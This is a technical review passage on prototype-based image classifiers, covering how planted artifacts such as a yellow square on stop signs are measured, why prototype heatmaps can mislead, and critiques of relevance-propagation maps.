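A test set, however large, measures only one trained model. Training is partly random, so another run on the same images can give a different accuracy. Gautam and colleagues report no repeated runs for these accuracies. When Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet four times on different portions of their data, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, both on bird species and on a set of ten kinds of animal. The CH-50 and CH-20 models differ by 1.2 points on bare signs. If their accuracies have a similar standard deviation, each model would need about ten runs for a difference that small to reach two standard errors.

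Results can vary more between runs when models rely on shortcuts. *Waterbirds* is a standard test in which a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), ordinary training on a version where the background always matches gave 46.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, with a spread of 6.9 points. The spread was 1.5 points when the training images included a few exceptions. A single run of a CH-100 model might be similarly unrepresentative, but variation between runs could not plausibly close a gap of 93.5 points.

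### Choosing a metric

The accuracy gap suits planted artifacts because the experimenter can test a model on the same image with and without the artifact. Papers should report both accuracies along with the gap, since a model that misclassifies every image has a gap of zero.

The *F1 score* combines missed stop signs with false ones. If TP is the number of stop signs the model finds, FN the number it misses and FP the number of other signs it calls "stop", then

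$$F_1=\frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}}.$$

*Worst-group accuracy* is the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and artifact. The next table gives these measures for the invented models, assuming that their only mistake on other signs is to classify them as stop signs.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap on stop signs | 1 point | 5 points |
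| F1, no squares | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| F1, squares on stop signs only | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| F1, squares on all signs | 96.5% | 76.9% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 95% | 40% |

When only stop signs have squares, as in the published artifact test set, F1 ranks Model B above Model A. F1 can reflect other signs being misclassified as stop signs only if the test includes the images that cause those errors. F1 also depends on how common each class is. With 5,000 other signs instead of 500, all with squares, Model B's F1 would fall from 76.9% to 25%, even though its error rates stayed the same. F1 is therefore most useful when the class proportions in the test set match those in actual use. The rates $R$ and $F$ are better for comparing experiments with different class proportions.

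Worst-group accuracy suits naturally occurring artifacts, such as a bird's background when nobody can photograph the same bird against two backgrounds. It also suits cases where failure on a rare combination of class and artifact would be serious. The measure needs categories, so a continuous artifact such as brightness must first be divided into bands. *DISCO* (2025), which presents a method for reducing bias, restricts the measure to data sets where both the class and the biasing attribute are categorical.

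A worst-group score can be low without a shortcut, since one group may contain harder pictures. The score also tends to be slightly too low because it is the lowest of several uncertain estimates. A model with a true accuracy of 95% on each of four groups of 597 independent images would have a worst-group score of about 94% on average. Both problems are further reasons to test a clean-trained baseline.

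### How current benchmarks build their groups

Researchers who study ordinary classifiers usually call an unreliable link between a feature and a class a *spurious correlation*. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses the standard definition of a group, which is one value of the misleading attribute combined with one class label. Two classes and two backgrounds therefore make four groups, the same layout as the four kinds of test image above.

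In Waterbirds, the images are cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) lists the number of training images in each group:

| Bird | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

So 95% of the training images of each kind of bird have the expected background. The 5,794 test images remove this link because each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, according to *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022). Other test sets reverse the link found in training, as some medical test sets do with the link between hospital and disease.

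The stop-sign training sets have fewer groups than Waterbirds. CH-100 corresponds to the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, and the only exceptions in CH-50 and CH-20 are bare stop signs. The CH sets have no counterpart to the 184 landbirds on water in Waterbirds, from which the model also learns that a water background doesn't guarantee a waterbird.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds can hide reliance on the background. Some researchers weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training images, as in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), partly because the small groups give uncertain estimates. With those weights, a model that misclassified every bird on an unexpected background could still average 95%.

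Waterbirds remains in wide use. *SAGE* (September 2026) combines it with MetaShift and with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading attribute is gender. Only 6% of the blond celebrities are men. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) also uses Waterbirds and CelebA, along with handwritten digits whose colour is the misleading attribute.

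Newer benchmarks give experimenters more control or add more attributes. Spawrious, described in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), contains images of four dog breeds. In one version, nine in ten training images of a breed share a typical background, and the test set changes which background goes with which breed. UrbanCars pastes a car and a second object onto a background, and either the object or the background can mislead the classifier. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) explains that this makes eight groups, since cars, objects and backgrounds each come in two kinds. A two-class artifact experiment with both a yellow square and a misleading background would also need eight groups.

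### Scores for prototype classifiers

Little of this work tests prototype classifiers. Schlinge and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool (a model whose classes can share prototypes) on about 13,000 animal photographs. They split the photographs by colour so that the training and test sets had different backgrounds. Accuracy was 90.0% for ProtoPNet, 89.9% for ProtoPool and 91.4% for PIP-Net, and they concluded that the shift caused no significant loss. However, they do not report accuracy on an unshifted split of the same photographs or accuracy by group, so it is unclear whether the models are robust to new backgrounds or the new backgrounds were not very misleading.

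*Concept bottleneck models*, a related family of interpretable models, have produced some discouraging group scores. They first estimate named features, such as "webbed feet", and then predict the class from those features. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) tested several on generated pictures of companion and working dogs. In training, 90% of the companion dogs stood in snow and 90% of the working dogs in jungle.

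| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 98.6% | 75.6% |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model | 91.2% | 19.3% |
| Label-free concept bottleneck model | 94.7% | 46.7% |
| Eisenberg and colleagues' model, which scores image regions separately | 97.7% | 87.4% |

Two of the interpretable models did much worse than the ordinary classifier on their hardest group. The averages show little of this gap. If the four groups were weighted equally, a model that scored 19.3% on one of them could average at most 79.8%, so the published average of 91.2% must give that group less than a quarter of the weight. Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that a model using a single list of concepts for the whole image can still let the snow or jungle influence its decision. Their own model can give less weight to regions that show only background. ProtoPNet also scores regions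 separately, but it keeps the best match from anywhere in the image, including the background.

Enouen and Galhotra report worst-group scores for PIP-Net in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, where it is one of the models they tried to repair. Their benchmarks were Waterbirds, MetaShift, CelebA and ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images. Some other papers report worst-group accuracy for a different kind of prototype. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), for example, a prototype represents a cluster of whole images, such as gulls standing upright, so its score provides little information about a classifier that compares patches.

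## Reading the prototype heatmaps, and where they mislead

The CH-100 model's 6.5% accuracy on bare signs shows that it relies on the yellow square, but only someone who already suspected the square would build the test sets needed to measure this. Most users would have only the model's explanations. For each prototype, these consist of a training image and a *prototype heatmap*, a coloured overlay that should mark the part of the image the prototype represents.

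### How 49 values become a picture

The software draws the heatmap by stretching a prototype's 7 by 7 grid of similarity values to the size of the image. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each value covers a 32 by 32 pixel square. Interpolation then blends neighbouring squares into smooth gradients of colour, but adds no information. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) warn in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that this blending leads non-experts to believe the model has estimated the importance of every pixel.

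ProtoPNet also draws a box around the highest 5% of the stretched values. These values cover about 2,500 pixels, so if they lie together, the box is roughly a 50 by 50 square. If two distant cells match almost equally well, the box must contain both and may cover most of the image. Since every grid has a top 5%, a box appears even when the prototype matches nothing well.

The heatmap also colours areas that made no difference to the decision, because only the largest of the 49 values enters the class score. ProtoTree, a prototype classifier with a decision tree in place of the last layer, avoids this by setting the other 48 values to zero before stretching the grid.

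### What one cell can depend on

Stretching the grid assumes that each cell describes the 32-pixel square at the same position in the image. But a cell's *receptive field*, the set of pixels that can affect its vector, is much larger. Each layer of the backbone combines neighbouring positions from the layer before. A layer with filters $k$ positions wide adds $(k-1)\times j$ pixels to the receptive field's width, where $j$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer's input. The table applies this rule to ResNet-34, the backbone of the stop-sign models.

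| Part of ResNet-34 | Output grid | Pixels between neighbouring cells | Width of receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 2 | 7 |
| Max-pooling | 56 × 56 | 4 | 11 |
| Stage 1 (6 convolutions) | 56 × 56 | 4 | 59 |
| Stage 2 (8 convolutions) | 28 × 28 | 8 | 179 |
| Stage 3 (12 convolutions) | 14 × 14 | 16 | 547 |
| Stage 4 (6 convolutions) | 7 × 7 | 32 | 899 |

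The layers that ProtoPNet adds after the backbone process one position at a time, so the receptive field stays 899 pixels wide. This is four times the width of the image, so even a corner cell of the feature map can depend on every pixel. Carmichael and colleagues also report that the receptive field of a ResNet-34 prototype classifier covers 100% of the image. They report the same figure for most of the backbones used in earlier work, with a low of about 70% for VGG-19.

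A cell over a stop sign's lettering can therefore contain information about a yellow square further down, and the heatmap would highlight the lettering even if the match depended on the square.

A finer grid makes the heatmap sharper, but a cell can still depend on an area of the image much larger than the square it covers. PIP-Net's original version, as Schlinge and colleagues note, has a 28 by 28 grid, so each cell covers a square only 8 pixels wide.

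However, the receptive field's width of 899 pixels is only an upper limit on how far from its square a cell gets its information, because the field includes pixels that have almost no influence. We need an experiment to measure the actual distance.

### The stop-sign heatmaps

Gautam and colleagues drew the heatmaps of all ten stop-sign prototypes in the CH-100 model. None clearly centred on the square. Prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to cover part of it, and the other eight did not look obviously suspicious. Yet the model still relied on the square after they deleted 6 and 8 and refitted the last layer, so other prototypes must have encoded it too.

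The heatmaps of two other models were also misleading. In CH-50, they tended to highlight areas next to the square, and a reader would have singled out prototypes 4 and 9 as representing it. In BD-15, where the square marks stop signs relabelled as speed limits, only one of the ten speed-limit prototypes appeared to represent the square. PRP maps, which show finer detail, later highlighted the square for nearly all ten prototypes in each model.

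These are readings by eye, and another viewer might have chosen different prototypes. Because the artifact is planted, an experimenter can check more objectively by running the same sign through the model with and without the square and recording how much each prototype's similarity score changes. If the score falls a lot without the square, the prototype depends on the square, even if its heatmap is brightest elsewhere.

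### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If a heatmap is faithful, hiding the pixels it ranks highest should sharply reduce the similarity score. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues tested this in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), using ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on photographs of birds and cars. They masked the top-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1% of the image, up to 2%, and measured how much similarity remained at the original position in the grid.

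They compared the stretched heatmap with PRP and SmoothGrad, two methods that trace the similarity score back through the network. SmoothGrad estimates how strongly each pixel affects the score and averages the estimates over several noisy copies of the image. The table converts their results for patches of test images into the average share of similarity that remained, so a lower number means a more faithful picture.

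| Model and images | Stretched heatmap | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG-19), cropped birds | 74% | 68% | 70% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cropped birds | 71% | 66% | 61% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cars | 88% | 71% | 68% |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), birds | 95% | 82% | 65% |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), cars | 91% | 84% | 71% |

The stretched heatmap came last in every row. For ProtoTree on birds, the pixels that this heatmap ranked highest hardly mattered. The differences are small for ProtoPNet on cropped birds. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that this is because the bird fills most of a cropped photograph, so even a badly placed heatmap is likely to land on something relevant.

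They also estimated how large an area a prototype depends on by masking progressively more of its training image, in the order given by PRP. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, average similarity fell below a fifth of its original value before they had masked 2% of the image. Two percent is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area of one grid square, though not necessarily the square that the heatmap highlights. For ProtoTree and the VGG-19 version of ProtoPNet, they had to mask about 7% to get the same drop.

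So a few pixels can matter far more than the rest, even when the receptive field covers the whole image. But the test may make the influential area look smaller than it is, because ProtoPNet's similarity score falls steeply near a perfect match. Moving a vector from a squared distance of 0 to 0.19 removes 80% of the score. Even after such a drop, the pixels that remain visible could still account for much of what the vector contains.

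### False alarms about the background

A misplaced heatmap can also make a sound model look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues checked the 2% of pixels that each method ranked highest against outlines of the birds. They counted a patch as irrelevant if less than 5% of those pixels lay on the bird.

The stretched heatmaps appear to overstate how much ProtoTree learned about branches and sky. They marked 35.4% of its prototypes as irrelevant, compared with 8.7% for SmoothGrad and 0.5%, a single prototype, for PRP. For patches of test images, the three figures were 51.9%, 14.5% and 0.5%. The two finer methods disagree, so the true share remains uncertain, but both put it far below the heatmap figure. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, trained on cropped birds, the heatmaps and PRP differed little, marking 2.0% and 1.3% of prototypes as irrelevant.

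Someone who searches for shortcuts with heatmaps may therefore delete a prototype that looks like background but represents part of a bird, or keep one that looks like lettering but responds to a yellow square.

### Changing the pixels outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether changes outside a prototype's box affect its score, which they should not if the box contains what the prototype responds to. For each bird photograph in the test set, they took the prototype with the highest similarity score and drew a box around the top 10% of its heatmap values. They then used an algorithm to alter only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps chosen to lower that prototype's score as far as possible.

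They measured how much of the score disappeared and how far the box moved. To calculate the movement, they divided the overlap of the old and new boxes by the total area the boxes cover, then subtracted the result from one. The movement is 0% if the box doesn't change and 100% if the two boxes don't overlap. The table also includes ProtoPool and another prototype classifier, TesNet, and gives averages over three training runs with a ResNet-34 backbone.

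| Model | Similarity score lost | Box movement | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

In ProtoPNet, changing pixels that the explanation presents as irrelevant lowered the best prototype's score by almost a quarter. That prototype also dropped an average of 13.5 places in a ranking against prototypes of other classes. Every model also lost accuracy, even though the algorithm that changed the pixels targeted only one prototype per image.

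TesNet may lose less score than ProtoPNet partly because ProtoPNet's similarity function is steep, so the smaller loss doesn't necessarily mean that TesNet's cells depend less on distant pixels. TesNet compares vectors by projecting one onto the other. Sacha and colleagues think this is the main reason for its good results, because removing TesNet's special training losses made little difference.

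This is also a worst-case test, since ordinary photographs don't contain noise designed to suppress a prototype. It shows that distant pixels can change the match, but not how often they do so in normal use.

### Matches that a person would not make

Even a heatmap in exactly the right place would not show which property of the highlighted area produced the match. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That… Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the model scores two patches as similar exactly when a person sees them as similar. They tested this in both directions on bird photographs.

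First they looked for patches that the model scores as similar but people don't see as similar. They started with correctly classified photographs in which, for example, a head prototype matched the bird's head. They added noise too faint to see, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, to move the best match somewhere else. In one example the head prototype matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than it had given the head, and the model still named the right species.

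In a larger test on 200 images, Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. They moved at least one on 99.5% of the images with a ResNet-18 backbone and on 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training the models on images with similar noise cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but it also reduced accuracy by about 20 points. Since somebody has to craft the noise, the result matters more for tampering than for everyday use.

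Their second test is closer to the stop-sign experiments, because it plants an artifact. They chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved the training images of those species as heavily compressed JPEGs. Compression leaves faint traces across the whole image, and people barely notice them. They then tested each model on two versions of the test set, one with the same 100 species compressed and one with no added compression.

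| Backbone | Same species compressed | No added compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

These averages understate how much the models relied on compression. The other 100 species have the same images in both test sets, so the entire drop comes from the compressed half. If the halves are about equal in size, accuracy on the compressed species fell by twice the difference in the table, or 63 to 72 points.

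The heatmaps did not reveal this. On compressed photographs, they showed the prototypes matching sensible parts of the birds. In Hoffmann and colleagues' examples, the best prototype's score dropped sharply when they switched to the uncompressed version of the same photograph, although a person would see almost no change. A heatmap can only show where a match occurs, and the compression artifacts covered the whole image, so any region it highlighted would contain them as well as part of the bird.

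Breaking the link between compression and species largely solved the problem. When each training image had a 50% chance of compression whatever its species, the ResNet-34 model scored 76.6% on the partly compressed test set and 77.7% on the original one, where an ordinary model scored 79.6%. The remedy sacrifices little accuracy, but it requires someone to know about the artifact beforehand.

### Bird species recognised through car prototypes

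Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, went further and replaced the prototypes. They used ProtoViT, a prototype classifier whose backbone is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. After training it on the 200 bird species, they replaced each prototype with the most similar patch they found in a collection of car photographs, then fine-tuned the model for ten epochs.

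The best version's accuracy on birds fell only from 87.2% with bird prototypes to 85.7%. A second version fell from 86.1% to 83.6%, and the smallest from 84.5% to 77.8%. But the explanations became absurd. In one, the main evidence that a bird was a least auklet was that its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

This can work because the prototypes are only reference points. The last layer receives each image's similarity to about 2,000 of them, and similarities to enough fixed points describe an image in detail, much as distances to several landmarks determine a position on a map. The prototypes don't need to resemble the image, so once fine-tuning has adjusted the weights, the car patches can serve almost as well as the bird patches.

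The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the displayed prototypes mean what they appear to mean, and that someone with full access to a model could give it misleading prototypes with little loss of accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek think the manipulation could be hard to spot when users see only small patches.

They conclude that the architecture is inherently uninterpretable, but the experiment can't establish that. In an ordinary ProtoPNet or ProtoViT, nobody swaps the prototypes after projection, so the car prototypes can't be used to judge how often ordinary prototype images mislead or whether they hide a shortcut. The attack also doesn't apply to PIP-Net, which has no stored prototypes to exchange.

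### Training the model to match its heatmaps

Several of these critics want to repair prototype classifiers. Sacha and colleagues propose two changes to training that discourage a cell from using distant pixels. The first covers parts of half the training images with one to six rectangles of grey or noise, each 10% to 50% of the image's width and height. The second is an alignment loss. The network processes the image a second time with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region blacked out, and the loss penalises any difference between the grids of similarity values from the two passes.

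| ProtoPNet on birds | Similarity score lost | Box movement | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Random masking | 5.0% | 16.7% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Masking and alignment loss | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

Masking alone produced most of the improvement on birds and also raised accuracy. On cars it made almost no difference, reducing the share of the score lost only from 28.4% to 28.3%, whereas masking and the alignment loss together reduced it to 1.3%. The alignment loss makes training take about 40% longer. ProtoPool improved much less, from 11.2% to 8.4%, even though its similarity function is designed to favour local matches.

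Training on the stop signs this way should make a prototype's heatmap more likely to cover the square if the prototype depends on it. The model could still learn the square, since a prototype that responds only to the square would satisfy the alignment loss perfectly. Random masks would sometimes hide the square, which might force the model to learn more of the sign. Sacha and colleagues tested only birds and cars, without planted artifacts.

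### Limiting the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues changed the architecture instead. Their model, PIXPNet, can use a backbone cut off at an earlier layer, before the receptive field covers the image. They also replaced the stretched heatmap with one based on the exact receptive fields, in which each pixel takes the highest similarity of any cell that can depend on it.

For the ResNet-34 stop-sign models, such a map would be a single colour, because every cell can depend on every pixel. The map would be accurate but useless, so the new map needs a smaller receptive field. The next table gives the average share of the image that a cell covers in four versions of PIXPNet, and their accuracy on uncropped bird photographs.

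| Backbone | Share of image covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt, cut after stage 3 | 100% | 81.8% |
| VGG-19 | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| VGG-16 | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-13, cut after the fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% |

In the most accurate version of PIXPNet, each cell still covers the whole image. By Carmichael and colleagues' own argument, this version can't truly localise to parts of objects, although they describe PIXPNet as the only model of its kind that does. A cell in the VGG-13 version covers an area equivalent to a 70 by 70 pixel square, which is small enough to call a part, but that version is about 6.5 points less accurate.

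One test compares the two kinds of map by starting with random noise and restoring a real image's pixels in the order each map ranks them. In the VGG-13 version, the similarity score returned to its original value after 13.0% of the pixels were restored using the new map, compared with 84.1% using the stretched one.

A small receptive field would let a user rule out some shortcuts with certainty, which no heatmap can do. If the yellow square lies outside the receptive field of the matching cell, the prototype's match in that image cannot depend on the square. If the square lies inside, the user still can't tell whether the match depends on it, because a 70-pixel area could easily contain both the square and some lettering.

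### Newer measurements

Schlinge and colleagues extended the misalignment benchmark to 22 measures, 13 of them new to prototype classifiers. They replaced the stretched heatmap with PRP, and the targeted attack with random noise outside the box. Random noise is closer to what a camera might produce but less likely to reveal a hidden dependence. Their measures track changes in the grid, the similarity score and the heatmap separately, which helps to locate a fault because the heatmap can move while the match stays in place.

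Other measures in the set compare the highlighted area with an outline of the object, as Xu-Darme and colleagues did for birds. These can reveal a prototype that responds to the background, but not one that responds to the yellow square, because the square is on the stop sign. A prototype that responded only to the square would get a perfect score. Detecting it requires an outline of the square itself, which is available in the stop-sign experiments because the experimenters added the square.

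## Tracing a prototype back to the pixels with relevance propagation

In the stop-sign models, a prototype heatmap does not account for the 33 convolutional layers between the image and the 7 by 7 grid. Gautam and colleagues proposed a replacement, *Prototypical Relevance Propagation* (PRP), which works backwards through those layers and gives each pixel a share of a prototype's similarity score. A *PRP map* shows these shares for one prototype on one image.

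### Layer-wise relevance propagation

PRP is a version of *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), a method for explaining ordinary neural networks. LRP starts with one of the network's outputs, usually a class score, and treats it as a quantity of "relevance" to divide up. It passes the relevance down to the units of the layer below in proportion to what each one contributed, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and all the contributions to $j$ add up to $z_j$, then unit $i$ receives from unit $j$

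$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

The shares sum to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Suppose unit $j$ has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2. These add up to $z_j = 2$, so the three units below get relevances of 3, 1 and −2, where the negative value marks evidence against the output. The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions almost cancel, because $z_j$ is then close to zero and the shares become very large. Some variants of LRP avoid this by handling positive and negative contributions separately, and PRP uses one of these variants in the convolutional layers.

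### From the similarity score to the pixels

PRP first assigns the whole similarity score $s$ to the grid cell with the best match:

$$R_{\text{cell}}=\begin{cases}s&\text{for the best-matching cell}\\0&\text{for the other 48 cells.}\end{cases}$$

This follows the model's own calculation.

Next, PRP divides $s$ among the cell's 128 channels, which are the numbers that make up its vector. Let $d_c$ be the squared distance between the cell and the prototype in channel $c$ alone. The channel's weight and its relevance are

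$$\gamma_c=\frac{1}{d_c+\varepsilon},\qquad R_c=\frac{\gamma_c}{\sum_k\gamma_k+\varepsilon}\,s ,$$

with $\varepsilon$ again equal to 0.0001. Here is the calculation for an invented cell with only three channels. The squared distances add up to 0.25, which gives a similarity score of $\log(1.25/0.2501)$, or 1.61.

| Channel | Squared distance $d_c$ | Weight $\gamma_c$ | Share | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
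| 1 | 0.01 | 99.0 | 76.8% | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 24.9 | 19.3% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 3.9% | 0.06 |

The channel whose value is closest to the prototype's gets most of the relevance, whatever that value is. If both values are zero, the channel counts as a perfect match and has a weight of 10,000, even though the zero may only mean that some feature is absent. On the training image that the prototype came from, all 128 distances are zero, so every channel gets the same share.

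The last step carries the relevance of each channel down through the convolutions. PRP uses the rule

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\,R_j ,$$

where $z^+$ keeps positive contributions and replaces negative ones with zero. In the earlier example, the units that contributed 3, 1 and −2 now receive 1.5, 0.5 and 0. This is one setting of a more general rule, in which $\alpha$ weights the positive contributions and $\beta$ the negative ones. PRP sets $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, so its maps cannot show pixels that counted against a match.

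The layer that takes the pixels as input needs a slightly different rule, because pixel values are bounded. For a pixel of value $x$ and a weight $w$, PRP calculates the contribution as $w(x-l)$ if the weight is positive and $w(x-h)$ if it is negative, where $l$ and $h$ are the smallest and largest pixel values. Neither can fall below zero, so the relevance stays non-negative down to the pixels.

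A map takes about 0.71 seconds to compute, compared with 0.001 seconds for a stretched heatmap. Gautam and colleagues consider this negligible because users need maps only after training. But computing maps of all ten stop prototypes on each of the 1,392 stop-class training images would take about two and three-quarter hours.

### The yellow square in the CH-50 maps

In the CH-50 model, where half of the training stop signs had the square, the heatmaps pointed to prototypes 4 and 9. The PRP maps for a marked stop sign put relevance on the square for all ten stop prototypes, clearly for 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10 and more weakly for 1, 6 and 8.

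The map for prototype 5 also marked the letters "ST", although all its relevance started from one grid cell. A stretched heatmap of a single cell can only show one connected patch, whereas a PRP map can show that the cell depends on separate parts of the image.

Prototypes 2 and 4 were also among the three strongest stop prototypes on a sign without the square, so they seem to encode some of the sign as well as the square. This fits the model's high accuracy on bare signs. Gautam and colleagues sorted the maps by hand and found that some prototypes mainly highlighted the square, while others highlighted the lettering or the corners of the sign. They left out prototypes 6 and 8 because of results from a separate test.

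### Adding pixels in order of relevance

That test, the *relevance ordering test*, measures whether the pixels that a map ranks highest raise the similarity score. Gautam and colleagues started with an image of random noise and replaced its pixels with those of a real stop sign, most relevant first, recording the score as they went. They did this for 50 randomly chosen stop signs, and again for the same 50 with the square added. They compared PRP's ordering with the heatmap's and with a random one.

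The score, averaged over the images and the ten stop prototypes, rose considerably faster with PRP than with the heatmaps, both with and without the square. The 2021 preprint also reports a version of the test that tracks the stop-class score instead, with the same outcome. So the pixels that PRP picks out affect the model's scores more than those under the brightest part of a heatmap.

Prototypes 6 and 8 already had high similarity scores at the start, when the image was pure noise. (These are not the CH-100 model's prototypes 6 and 8.) Gautam and colleagues concluded that the two had learned nothing specific. If they match real images of every class equally well, they only add a constant to the stop score.

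PRP put some relevance on the square for prototypes 6 and 8, yet both score highly on images that contain neither a square nor a sign. Relevance on the square is therefore not enough to prove that a prototype depends on it, which makes the count of ten less certain.

### Does the map depend on the prototype?

Critics of LRP had raised a more general doubt before PRP existed. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined methods that replace the ordinary gradient with a modified rule for passing relevance backwards. It found that most of these methods nearly ignore the later layers of a network, including the ones that decide between classes. The LRP rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ was among the worst affected.

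The problem comes from discarding negative contributions. Passing relevance through one layer then amounts to multiplying it by a matrix without negative entries. Take a small invented example with two units in each layer:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column means that the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second. After five such layers, the split is 57.2% to 42.8% if all the relevance starts on the first unit and 57.0% to 43.0% if it all starts on the second, which is almost the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The starting point then affects only the overall scale, which software normally removes before displaying a map.

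They confirmed this on 200 ImageNet photographs with two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For one photograph, the VGG-16 maps of the evidence for "Persian cat" and for "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. The maps also hardly changed when the experimenters replaced the weights of the later layers with random numbers.

The criticism applies to PRP's rule, although Sixt and colleagues tested the composite strategy that PRP borrows, not PRP itself. That strategy uses the basic LRP rule for fully connected layers and the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ rule for convolutions. On VGG-16, the basic rule preserved some information about the starting point, but that information could only rescale regions of the map, not bring out different details within them. On ResNet-50, the composite strategy did not solve the problem. PRP has even less protection, because a ProtoPNet has no fully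 connected layer between the prototypes and the pixels. The channel shares are also non-negative, so PRP never uses a negative number as it propagates relevance back to the pixels.

Information about which prototype the map is for fades in this process. A prototype affects its map in two ways, by selecting the best-matching cell and by setting the channel shares. The effect of the cell may partly survive, since relevance starting at one corner of the grid doesn't spread evenly over the image. The effect of the channel shares is more likely to be lost. If the fading is as strong as in ResNet-50, two stop prototypes that match at the same cell will have nearly the same map, even if one encodes the square and the other the lettering. The differences between the CH-50 maps don't rule this out, because the prototypes may have matched at different cells.

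The relevance ordering test cannot show whether a PRP map is specific to its prototype. It compares PRP with a blurred heatmap and a random order, and a map of whatever the backbone responds to most strongly could beat both. A stricter version would rank the pixels by one prototype's map and track another prototype's score. If the second score rose just as fast, the maps would not distinguish the two prototypes. Gautam and colleagues report no such comparison and did not check whether PRP maps change when the later weights do.

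### Replies to the criticism

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom developed LRP, defended it in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They argued that randomising weights is a poor way to rank explanation methods. The usual check rewards any method whose maps look different afterwards, so one that produces pure noise scores very well. Randomising a layer also changes the network less than one might expect. In ResNet-34, the backbone of the stop-sign models, *skip connections* carry signals around each pair of convolutions. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

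They also replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Several LRP variants found regions that mattered more to the prediction than the ones gradient methods found. This agrees with PRP's good result in the ordering test.

But these arguments answer only part of the criticism. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model should change its explanations, and they object mainly to using the amount of change to rank explanation methods. In the cat and spaniel example, the experimenters kept the network fixed and changed only the class being explained. Some overlap between the two maps is reasonable, since both classes use the same early layers, but near-identical maps don't show what distinguishes one class from the other. The equivalent change in a ProtoPNet is to explain a different prototype.

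Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer an explanation for both sets of results. They argue that maps of this kind show which parts of the input reach the later layers, rather than how important each part is to the output. For a network with one hidden layer and enough random weights, they proved that the map approximates the input image. Training makes the map more selective. In a trained VGG-16, it kept the outline of a bird but lost the leaves and branches behind it. Removing high-ranking pixels disrupts the prediction because those pixels feed many active units, while randomising the later weights leaves most of the map intact.

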